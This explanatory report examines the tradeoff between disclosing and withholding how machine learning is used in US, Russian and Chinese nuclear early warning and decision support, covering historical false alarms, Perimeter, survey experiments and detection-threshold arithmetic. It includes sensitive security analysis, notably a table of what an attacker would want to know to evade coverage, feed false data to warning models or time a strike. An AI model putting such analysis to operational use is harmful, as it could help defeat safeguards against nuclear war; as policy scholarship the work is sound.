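# Transparency and Security in Disclosing How AI Is Used in Nuclear Early Warning and Decision Support

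## What do nuclear warning and decision-support systems do, and where does AI enter them?

Nuclear early warning systems use satellites and radars to detect and report missile launches before the warheads arrive. Their data feed an attack assessment, the judgment of whether an attack is real, who launched it, how large it is and where the warheads are heading. Decision-support tools organise information, forecasts or options for the people who decide on a response, without making the decision. All three are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, hardware and software through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces.

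Nuclear warning and decision-support systems have used software since the Cold War. Much of it follows fixed rules written by engineers, such as raising an alert when a heat signature passes a set level. Some governments are now trying machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples. Rivals have reasons to ask where it is used, because a state that fears its opponent's computers might mistake sunlight for a missile, or fire without a human order, may keep its own forces on higher alert. But the details that would answer their questions, such as which signals a system misreads, would also help an attacker blind or fool it. In this transparency–security tradeoff, information that lets a rival check a state's conduct can also help the rival attack that state. The severity of the tradeoff depends on the system, and open sources describe American systems in far more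 detail than any others.

### Authority and the systems that carry it

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguishes two terms that writers often confuse. In US doctrine, nuclear command and control (NC2) is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear weapon operations through established command lines. Its five functions are managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once a decision is made. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the means of doing this, including facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. If a President chooses to wait for more information, that choice is NC2, while the satellite, display and telephone line that inform it are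 parts of NC3.

The US nuclear command and control architecture has about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, by one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Most of them also serve conventional missions, according to a US government audit quoted in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. An AI tool that the military bought for conventional war can therefore affect what a nuclear commander knows.

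In a September 2026 speech, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (Shanahan, 2026), Shanahan conceded that the NC2/NC3 distinction can look pedantic, especially to officials from other nuclear states, none of which organise their decisions as the United States does. He thinks it matters more now because advanced AI can affect both. A program that discards a radar track changes the systems (NC3), while one that drafts the President's options affects the exercise of authority (NC2), even if no one has delegated anything to it.

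### From a heat signature to a decision

Infrared satellites, most of them in very high orbits, detect the heat of a long-range missile's engines during the boost phase, the first minutes of powered flight. SIPRI's *The Role of Space Systems in Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) explains that this can be the first indication of an attack, and that radar then supplies the trajectory. The main US satellites of this kind form the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States retired the last two satellites of the previous generation, which dated from 1970. The country is preparing to field a new architecture.

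One of the fullest public descriptions of the next steps is in a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under freedom-of-information law, and its director analysed it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction since, though Hayes judges that the main design still holds.

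The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means distinguishing a launch or a nuclear explosion from known satellites and from background noise such as aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out from features such as location and direction whether the event threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres, by voice or from computer to computer. Each role has its own trade-off between performance and false reports, which operators can adjust. For example, a more sensitive detection setting catches fainter launches but also picks up more glare. According to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

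A ground radar can track the missile once it climbs above the radar's horizon. The 2011 instruction lists radar sites in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. Software then matches radar tracks to satellite detections, which filters out some false alarms and sharpens the estimate of where the warheads will land. It also has to delete duplicate reports, because sensors send each report over both a fast everyday link and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack.

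The correlated picture goes into the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system, which serves the President, the Secretary of Defense, the senior military leadership and the Canadian government, among others. At NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, a missile and space cell determines the characteristics of the attack and joins conferences that link the command centres. NORAD's commander validates and assesses the event. Hayes notes that for short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because the flight is so short. But for an attack on the homeland, the instruction requires warning that is unambiguous as well as timely.

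Saltini and colleagues describe decision-assistance software, used at STRATCOM, NORAD and other command centres, that then presents leaders with options and their consequences under time pressure. If the President orders a launch, he or she gives identifying codes from a card and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. According to Brookings (2020), officials check that the order came from the President, and weapons crews run their own checks before firing.

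If the United States wants to fire before an incoming attack lands, warning, decision and launch must all happen within the missiles' flight time. A missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Analysts cited there estimate that, once the mechanical and administrative steps are accounted for, the President would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, notes that in other cases the pressure may last hours or days, and that a President can always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information.

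### Launch on warning, and why two kinds of sensor

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before the warheads land. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States both stay ready to do this. The argument for keeping the option is that missile silos and many command centres are at fixed, known positions, so a leader who waits may have fewer weapons left and a damaged system for directing them. Critics outside the US government respond that the time pressure could cause an accidental launch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Much of the dispute depends on how large a force would survive, since a state with enough submarines safely at sea loses less by waiting.

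A state that might launch nuclear weapons in response to a warning needs that warning to be right. The United States seeks confirmation from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar, an approach specialists call "dual phenomenology". For example, sunlight on high clouds can look like a rocket's heat to an infrared satellite, but it does not return a radar echo.

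Two kinds of sensor protect better against false alarms when their errors have unrelated causes. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a one in 1,000 chance of showing a false attack on a given day. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both do so on the same day is one in a million. But if a shared component, such as a computer that processes both data streams, has a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting both, the combined risk rises to roughly one in 10,000. That is about a hundred times higher, and better sensors would barely reduce it. Planners take this risk seriously because of past false alarms, such as those of 1980 and 1983.

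Published accounts differ on when the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues say an alert goes out only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, apply the rule before a retaliatory launch. According to Hayes's summary, STRATCOM uses it to set the threat level of an event that a satellite has already detected. These accounts could all be true, but an outsider cannot tell from them what American officers would do if the satellites showed an attack and the radars detected nothing.

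### Fixed rules and machine learning

Saltini and colleagues give the most systematic public list of what computers already do in this chain and where AI might be used. The table arranges their list by step and adds the two American projects described below.

| Step | Long-standing automation | Machine learning on trial or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection | Alert when a signal passes a preset threshold | Sorting real launches from false tracks |
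| Radar tracking | Algorithms that pick out a warhead from other objects | Telling warheads from decoys |
| Data fusion | Matching detections to tracks, deleting duplicate messages | Combining many sensor and intelligence feeds, with confidence scores |
| Attack assessment | Automated characterisation of the threat | Faster confirmation, and attribution to a particular actor |
| Options for the leader | Decision-assistance software, automatic reports on the state of the forces | Recommended courses of action, strike options that change with new intelligence |
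| Transmitting the order | Pre-programmed composition of messages after a human decision | Keeping command messages moving through a damaged network |

Systems can be hard to place in one column. Public descriptions often use the word "algorithm" without specifying whether an engineer wrote the rule or a program learned it, and a single product can contain both kinds of rule.

How much of the right-hand column already exists is disputed. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated. Their best evidence is STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress, in which its commander, General Anthony Cotton, described AI as central to modernising NC3 but insisted that human judgment stays final. They also cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weaker support, because the work concerns laboratory research and the risks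 of the models themselves and has no evident link to warning. They acknowledge that much of their account is inferred from open literature.

Shanahan, writing two months later, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures, but considered indirect use in neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems almost certain. Part of the gap comes from wording. The Space Force had already announced a machine-learning project for its missile-warning satellites, and STRATCOM's instruction defines warning as an NC3 function. Shanahan's statement is easier to defend if "directly" refers to launch decisions and the formal steps around them.

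### False tracks and fused data

The Space Force project is called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. It won $3 million in an internal competition and had a total budget of $5.4 million, according to an official announcement, *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The developers used logs of past operations to inform their proposed algorithms, which weigh dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, they found that the method could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event.

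Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) named Northrop Grumman, a large US defence contractor, as the developer and SBIRS as the system meant to use the software. John Stengel, a director at the company, said the software was needed because more sensitive space sensors generate more false tracks. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* reported a plan to install it in the SBIRS ground stations and start using it in 2025.

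The 80% figure is impressive, but at the ratio the Space Force gave, operators would still face about 240 false tracks for each real one. The claim that no real event was lost is harder to assess because the announcement does not specify how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the mix matched everyday operations, the sample held only about 83 real events. Missing none of 83 is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to three or four per cent, which is far too high for this purpose. The developers may well have used many more real tracks. New weapons are a separate difficulty because, as Stengel noted, the company must add them to the training scenarios as other countries develop them.

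The two accounts also differ on the human role. In the Space Force's version, the software reduces the number of false events operators see. In Stengel's, it marks a track as doubtful but still shows it to the operator, who decides. Operators can catch the software's mistakes only if they see the tracks it doubts. Neither announcement makes clear which version the Space Force chose or whether the software went into service. In September 2025, Space Operations Command (2025) accepted new data-processing software for its missile-warning squadron in Colorado, with gains in speed and accuracy. Its announcement does not mention machine learning.

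A broader effort began in September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military, issued a request for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026). The system does not exist yet, but officials want software that fuses radar and other sensor feeds, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software should attach a confidence score to its alerts, show its reasoning and record where the data came from. Bidders must also document their models and their training and test data so that the government can evaluate them.

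Its alerts are meant to support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In the first arrangement an analyst works on each alert before it takes effect, in the second a person supervises and can step in, and in the third the alert passes straight to another machine. The office leaves all three open. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presented the project as help for overworked missile-defence crews and described the goal as an open-source system, although the request mentions only open standards and non-proprietary formats. The project description does not mention nuclear warning. It is unknown whether the engine would ever feed the system that warns the President, but that is the kind of indirect route that worries Shanahan.

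Fusion could weaken the two-sensor rule. Richter and Tom, writing about China, argue that when a model merges several sensors into one verdict, operators may no longer be able to trace it back to separate sources. Under time pressure, they may trust one confident answer over the agreement of two independent systems. The merged verdict then acts like the shared computer in the arithmetic above. The American demand for a record of where each piece of data came from would help, if someone has time to check it.

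### Russia and China

Very little is public about AI in the warning systems of the other two largest nuclear powers. An Institute for Security and Technology (2020) paper on Russia describes how the country's warning system decayed after the Soviet collapse, when several radars ended up outside Russian territory and most of the satellites reached or neared the end of their working lives. Moscow later began to modernise the system. This history of hardware gives no basis for judging what software now turns Russian sensor data into a warning, or whether any of that software learns from examples. No Russian counterpart to the STRATCOM instruction is publicly known.

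Richter and Tom have studied the technical literature on China's systems. The US Defense Department assesses that China has the large radars and infrared satellites needed to strike back before an incoming attack detonates. Researchers with military affiliations have published work on using machine learning to fuse sensor data and recognise ballistic missiles faster, and several Chinese analysts expect AI to help separate real alarms from false ones. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a firm two-sensor rule and prefers technical remedies for false alarms. They also point to signs of caution, including a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used past false alarms to argue against automated retaliation.

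Journal articles show what interests researchers, which may differ from what the armed forces have installed, and a safeguard may exist even if no one writes about it. Richter and Tom acknowledge that it is difficult to judge with high confidence whether China requires two kinds of confirmation.

### The layers of an architecture

Architecture here means the sensors, data links, models, thresholds, human checkpoints and fallbacks that make up a warning and decision-support system, and how they fit together. Governments can usually disclose some parts and withhold others, so it helps to split the architecture into six layers.

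1. Policy: who may order the use of nuclear weapons, whether launch on warning is an option, and what a government forbids AI to do. Cotton's statement that human judgment stays final belongs here.
2. Human checkpoints: the points at which a person must confirm, reject or pass on a result. Examples are the operator who reviews a doubtful track, the NORAD commander who validates an event and the officials who verify a presidential order.
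3. Testing and oversight: who evaluates software before it enters service and who approves changes to it. In the 2011 instruction a missile-warning office at STRATCOM controls the architecture and procedures, partly through review boards.
4. Performance: how often the system misses a launch or reports a false one, and how fast it works. The 80% cut in false tracks is a figure of this kind.
5. Sensors and thresholds: what the sensors cover, how they combine, and how strong a signal must be to raise an alert. The locations of the main US radars are public, while the settings that trigger an alert are not.
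6. Models and data: the learned programs themselves, the features they weigh and the examples that trained them. The Space Force has named three of the dozens of features that its false-track software uses.

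## Why would a rival be reassured by knowing how AI is used?

Supporters of telling a rival how AI is used in nuclear warning argue that both sides face a shared danger. If one state's system reports an attack that is not happening, the other state could be struck in retaliation, so each has an interest in how reliable the other's system is. Supporters also argue that a government without facts about its rival's software assumes the worst. Because it expects a hasty or automated response, it speeds up its own procedures and automates more of them, and the rival does the same. Accurate information would slow this cycle by showing each side that the other still has people checking what the computers report.

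In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, published by the advocacy group Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Higgins (2025) argues that openness could help avoid "a dangerous race to over-automate nuclear systems". In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Messmer (2025) wants all nuclear-armed states to discuss the role of AI in their forces, and expects such talks to build confidence over time. Neither gives an example of disclosure that slowed automation. Governments have hardly tried it. The nuclear-armed states have held no sustained talks on how they put human control into practice, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

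Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it is too early to judge empirically how AI affects the risk of nuclear war. Most of the evidence for and against the argument therefore concerns older computer systems.

### When one side's alarm endangers the other

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a Soviet missile attack. Test software that simulated such an attack had somehow passed into the live display, and the same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a President would direct a nuclear war, though the President was not aboard. These details come from declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newspapers blamed a staff member who had loaded the wrong tape,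 but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter five days later that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that nobody had informed the top American leaders worried him most. He would have wanted to know what caused the error, which checks caught it and who would decide if it happened again. In December, Washington called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered that they wrote out of "profound and natural concern". According to Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012), Pentagon officials saw the letter as a polemical ploy.

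Brezhnev's question about who was informed is still hard to answer. According to the 2012 account, a military aide called and woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, during the November alarm, but the Arms Control Association dates that call to June 1980.

On 3 and 6 June 1980, a NORAD computer garbled its routine messages to the other command centres. The messages normally reported "000" missiles launched, but some of the zeros became twos, so 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared to be on their way. Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again.

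Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind, starting a chain reaction. A US defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. Moscow would have wanted to know that the bombers were reacting to a faulty message, that no sensor had detected a missile and that American officers compared the message with the sensor data before going further. The Soviets also had an interest in both things Brown told Carter in a secret memo that TIME later quoted, which were that the automated parts of the system might occasionally give "ambiguous or misleading indications" and that there was no chance of an irreversible act as a result.

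On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Messmer recounts that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would involve only five, and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He treated the report as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. Washington would have wanted to know about that flaw, but so would anyone planning to deceive the system. Washington would also have wanted to know whether Soviet leaders would wait for radar confirmation, and whether another officer would have shared Petrov's doubts. Horowitz thinks that war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That is hard to establish, because the ground radars would have had no missiles to detect and it is unclear how long Soviet leaders would have waited for them.

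In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. By the usual account, it had notified Moscow in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile, and the alert went up to President Yeltsin. Russia needed its radar crews to have the launch date and flight path. Western governments would have wanted to know that a launch notice could get lost inside the Russian system.

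People or independent sensors stopped each of these alarms, which Brown took as evidence that "human safeguards" worked. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, is less confident. He argues that if the American errors had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis, officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers. William Odom, a White House military adviser, had similar doubts in autumn 1979. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he argued against launching missiles on an electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough". So the danger to the other side was real, but we cannot judge its size from four alarms that ended safely.

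### What governments assume when they lack facts

A Soviet computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American nuclear first strike, shows how a state that knows too little about a rival can come to fear the worst. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), drawing on a 1990 report by a US presidential advisory board on intelligence, describes how Soviet officials fed the program selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

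VRYAN, an early decision-support tool, supports the claim that governments assume the worst. It also shows a limit of disclosure, because new facts about a rival will help only if officials consider them, and officials may select only the data that fit their fears.

American officials made different mistakes. They read Brezhnev's letter as propaganda, and in 1980 one of them merely hoped that Soviet safeguards were sound. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote at the time that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. A lack of information can therefore make governments worry too little as well as too much. Knowing more could still help those that worry too little, for example by leading them to avoid moving bombers in ways that a fragile foreign system might misread.

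A government must also have facts to share, and its rival must be able to believe them. The American reply to Brezhnev was broadly right that people had caught the error, but its tone was insulting and it gave no details that Moscow could check. Washington could not have fully explained the cause anyway, because its own engineers did not understand it. With machine learning, governments could more often be unable to explain a false alarm. Messmer notes that it is difficult to understand how a neural network, one kind of machine learning, reached a particular decision, and that the decision cannot necessarily be replicated.

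### Perimeter, a partly automated system kept secret

The best-known case of fear leading to automation is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Soviet leaders worried that an American strike on Moscow could kill them and cut the links to their missiles before they could order retaliation. They had some reason to worry, since American war plans included nuclear command centres among the targets to destroy as quickly as possible.

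According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the system did nothing until someone activated it. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If not, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. The bunker crew could then fire special rockets that transmitted launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Horowitz notes that accounts disagree about how the system functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some form of it may still be active.

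Moscow did not announce Perimeter. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer turned analyst, brought it to public attention in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, describes Blair's unease that the system gave launch orders to so few people with so much automation.

Earlier disclosure could have calmed or alarmed Washington, depending on which facts Moscow gave out. If American planners had known that killing the Soviet leaders would not prevent retaliation, they would have had less reason to plan such an attack. They might also have been reassured to learn that someone had to switch the system on and that a crew had to take the final step. But if Moscow had announced only that a machine could pass on launch authority, the system would probably have sounded like a doomsday device. A full description of the sensors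 would have shown an attacker what to disable or imitate.

Perimeter also gives reason to doubt that more automation always means a quicker launch. A Soviet leader who trusted it had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because retaliation no longer depended on his survival. An American who knew only that the system was automated could easily have concluded that it made a quick launch more likely.

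The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared losing the ability to strike back, and facts about American software would not have removed that fear. More generally, Horowitz expects that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack), the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. North Korea and Pakistan might therefore be more tempted to automate than the United States. He adds that leaders dislike giving up control and that armed forces want weapons that work, so even frightened states have reasons to hold back. If he is right, disclosure about AI can reduce only the pressure to automate that comes from uncertainty about the rival's computers. A state that fears for the survival of its missiles would need other reassurance, such as limits on the forces that threaten them.

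### When the truth is frightening

Accurate information could show a rival that a system is more dangerous than expected. A state planning a first strike would want to find the other side's missiles, destroy as many as possible, then detect and intercept the few that survive. Software that quickly fuses data from many sensors would help with all of this, but it would also help a state that only wants good warning.

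Horowitz describes how AI might combine drone and satellite data to follow mobile missile launchers almost in real time, and how sensors in narrow sea passages might detect missile submarines. He doubts that either would work well enough to disarm a major power. Launchers move after a sensor finds them and before a weapon arrives, and underwater sensors have limited power and communication. But a rival's planners may be less sceptical. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for software that delivers results within two to five seconds could look to them like careful defence or preparation for an attack.

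A state can choose what to disclose. It could describe the points at which people check the software and say little about how fast or accurate the software is, but a rival would notice the omission and might suspect that the missing facts were the threatening ones.

This objection is also in some tension with the idea that governments assume the worst. If a rival already believes that a system can support a first strike, the truth can hardly frighten it more. The objection applies only when the rival has underestimated the system, and the American attitude in 1980 suggests that this can happen. A state therefore has a reason to stay silent if its software is better than its rivals realise, and also if it is worse, because disclosure would reveal its weaknesses.

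### Threats that depend on a machine

A promise to keep people in charge could also reduce a state's bargaining power. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver knows that the first can no longer swerve. An automated launch system might have the same effect, because a leader may shrink from starting a nuclear war, but a computer does not take the consequences into account unless someone has programmed it to.

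Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other AI launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should use force anyway. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

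| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person saw one of the two versions | Same, with milder wording | Each MP saw both versions, in random order |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | About 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both) |
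| Support for crossing Putin's red line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first public survey, 20% of respondents strongly opposed crossing the red line after the automated threat, compared with 10.9% after the ordinary one. The second survey's milder wording left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override.

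The result for MPs is the most relevant to policy and the hardest to interpret. They were less willing to resist the automated threat even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. Nine points in a sample of 117 is about ten or eleven people, and MPs' answers to an imagined crisis may not predict what they would do in a real one.

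Respondents in both versions read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those in the automated version also read that it had confirmed the system was on. The experiments therefore measure the effect of automation that the other side knows about and believes in. A state that hides an automated system gains none of this leverage, so a government that wants to coerce others has a reason to publicise automation. The results also imply that such a government would lose leverage by making a believable promise of human control. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the United States, Britain, France and China have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, while Russia has not.

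A state with no plan to automate its launches should give up less by reassuring a rival. We can learn little from the experiments about software that only sorts satellite tracks or summarises data, because every automated threat in them involved the launch itself. A state could disclose how it checks its warning software without making its nuclear threats less credible.

### Leaving the rival unsure

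Some governments have deliberately kept their response to a warning vague. The Reagan administration's National Security Decision Directive 13, published by the National Security Archive, stated that the United States should not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner" but should leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how it would respond. Planners considering a strike on American missile silos therefore had to allow for the silos being empty. This uncertainty gave the United States much of the benefit of launch on warning without committing it to act on every alarm.

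Harold Brown had made a similar case in 1970, before he joined the Carter administration. He thought the possibility of launch on warning made a Soviet attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". Paul Nitze, a veteran official, objected that the policy would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis because of the risk of a false alarm.

Secrecy about AI could extend this kind of ambiguity. A rival that cannot tell how much time software has saved an American President must plan for a very quick American response. But the same uncertainty might push the rival to launch its own weapons earlier in a crisis, before they can be destroyed.

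A government can avoid much of this conflict by separating what its leader would choose from how it checks its warnings. Reagan's directive was about the leader's choice. A government could explain how it tests its software and who reviews the results without saying whether its leader would ever launch on warning. A rival's belief that the software might mistake clouds for missiles does not obviously strengthen deterrence. However, some facts bear on both the choice and the checks. If a government revealed how many confirmations it requires and how long they take, an attacker could estimate how soon that government might retaliate.

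Schwartz and Horowitz's 2025 paper offers limited evidence on vagueness. All respondents first read a warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Members of the public then read one of the explicit threats, and MPs read both. In the first public survey, 35% thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat. MPs' average estimate of the likelihood rose only from 34.3% to between 38% and 40%. Vague threats were weaker than clear ones, at least in Britain. But the surveys tested vague wording, and secrecy about warning systems could have a different effect. Someone who sees the risk of an accident as useful pressure on an opponent would still have a reason to keep that opponent uncertain about the software.

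## What could an attacker do with the same information?

Many of the facts that would reassure a rival would also help an attacker. If Washington told Moscow which tracks U.S. warning software discards as false, Russian officers could better judge the risk of a false alarm, but Russian planners could also look for ways to make a real warhead resemble a discarded track.

An attacker could do five kinds of harm: send missiles where the sensors see poorly, feed the system false or corrupted data, break into its networks, time an attack to land before the assessment is complete, or strike the sensors and command sites. For each, the table shows what the attacker would want to know and which layers of the architecture a government would have to disclose to reveal it.

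| Harm | What the attacker would want to know | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Evading coverage | Regions and missile types that the system detects poorly, and how faint a signal can be without raising an alert | Performance, sensors and thresholds, models and data |
| Feeding false or corrupted data | The features a model weighs, the source of its training examples, how far operators trust it | Models and data, human checkpoints |
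| Intruding into networks | Who supplies the software, how updates enter and who approves them | Testing and oversight |
| Timing an attack | How long each step takes, how many confirmations it needs, whether leaders would launch on warning | Policy, human checkpoints, performance |
| Striking sensors and command sites | Which sites matter most, what replaces them and who works there | Sensors and thresholds, human checkpoints |

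A promise that people will make the final decision gives an attacker very little useful information. Disclosures about policy would mainly help an attacker with timing, since they could show whether the other side would launch on warning.

### Gaps in coverage

A blind spot is a region, trajectory, signal type or situation that a warning system detects poorly or misreads. The best-documented examples are those in Russia's system after the Cold War, which outsiders found without the Russian government's help. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed that system from the physics of missile detection, the satellites' orbits and information the US Defense Department had released.

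Russia lost radars in the Soviet collapse, including one in Latvia that watched for attacks from the Atlantic, and no radar covered one corridor from the Pacific. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that Russia's ageing satellites could watch the American missile fields for at most 17 hours a day. The three analysts concluded that American submarines could send Trident missiles through the Pacific gap and destroy Moscow without any warning.

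Forden and colleagues also used data rates to infer that each Russian satellite watched less than a tenth of the Earth's visible face. An American satellite of the time filtered most of its data in orbit and would have needed a link about 200 times faster to send everything to the ground. Russian satellites transmitted only about 15 times faster than American ones and apparently filtered nothing.

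They published this because they thought the gaps made a mistaken Russian launch more likely, and they suggested that the United States could help Russia build two radars to close the gaps in its radar coverage. But a map of the gaps would also have been useful to anyone planning an attack. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, later doubted that the gaps were so dangerous. He argued that Soviet planners had expected an attack only in a crisis, when they would have time to disperse mobile launchers and move leaders to bunkers. Russian forces therefore did not rely on the warning system in peacetime, and operators who distrusted it were less likely to act on a false alarm. If he is right, the gaps created less danger of an accident, but an attacker could still have used them.

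Outside analysis has limits, however. Analysts disagree about whether Russia's newer Tundra satellites can look straight down and pick out a missile against the bright background of the Earth. If they can only watch the planet's edge, where a missile stands out against dark space, they cannot cover most of the oceans. Podvig told Washington Monthly (2022) that the satellites "appear" to be able to look down, but gave no hard information. Postol disagreed, and in slides put online by the Los Alamos Study Group (2022), a disarmament group, he took the satellites' orbits as a sign that they still watched the edge.

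Two specialists disagree about whether Russia can monitor the oceans for missile launches, and an answer from Moscow could settle the question. Washington would be glad to learn that Russia can, because Russia would then not mistakenly believe that missiles were coming from an empty ocean. But an admission that it cannot would confirm a route for a surprise attack.

Machine learning adds blind spots that a map of radars would not show. A model may misread a type of missile that was missing from its training examples, which is why the developer of the Space Force's false-track software has to add new weapons to it as other countries develop them. If a government listed the missile types in its training data to show how thoroughly it had trained its software, other countries could see whether their own missiles were missing.

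### What a false-alarm rate gives away

A rival would probably most like to hear the rate of false alarms. Disclosing it is a problem because the rate depends partly on how strong a signal must be to raise an alert. Forden and colleagues describe how each American warning satellite of the previous generation scanned the visible face of the Earth every 10 seconds and sent to the ground only the signals that exceeded a preset threshold.

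In an example with invented numbers, a sensor gives each observation a score. When nothing is happening, the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 0. During a real attack, the curve is centred on 3. Both curves have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. The system raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per look | Chance of detecting the attack per look | Centre of a signal that has a 90% chance of escaping one look |
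|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 84% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 1.72 |

With a threshold of 2, noise causes a false alarm when it rises more than two standard deviations above its average, which happens in 2.3% of looks. A typical attack signal is one standard deviation above that threshold, so the system detects it 84% of the time. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts false alarms to 0.13% of looks, but the system then misses half the attacks on any one look.

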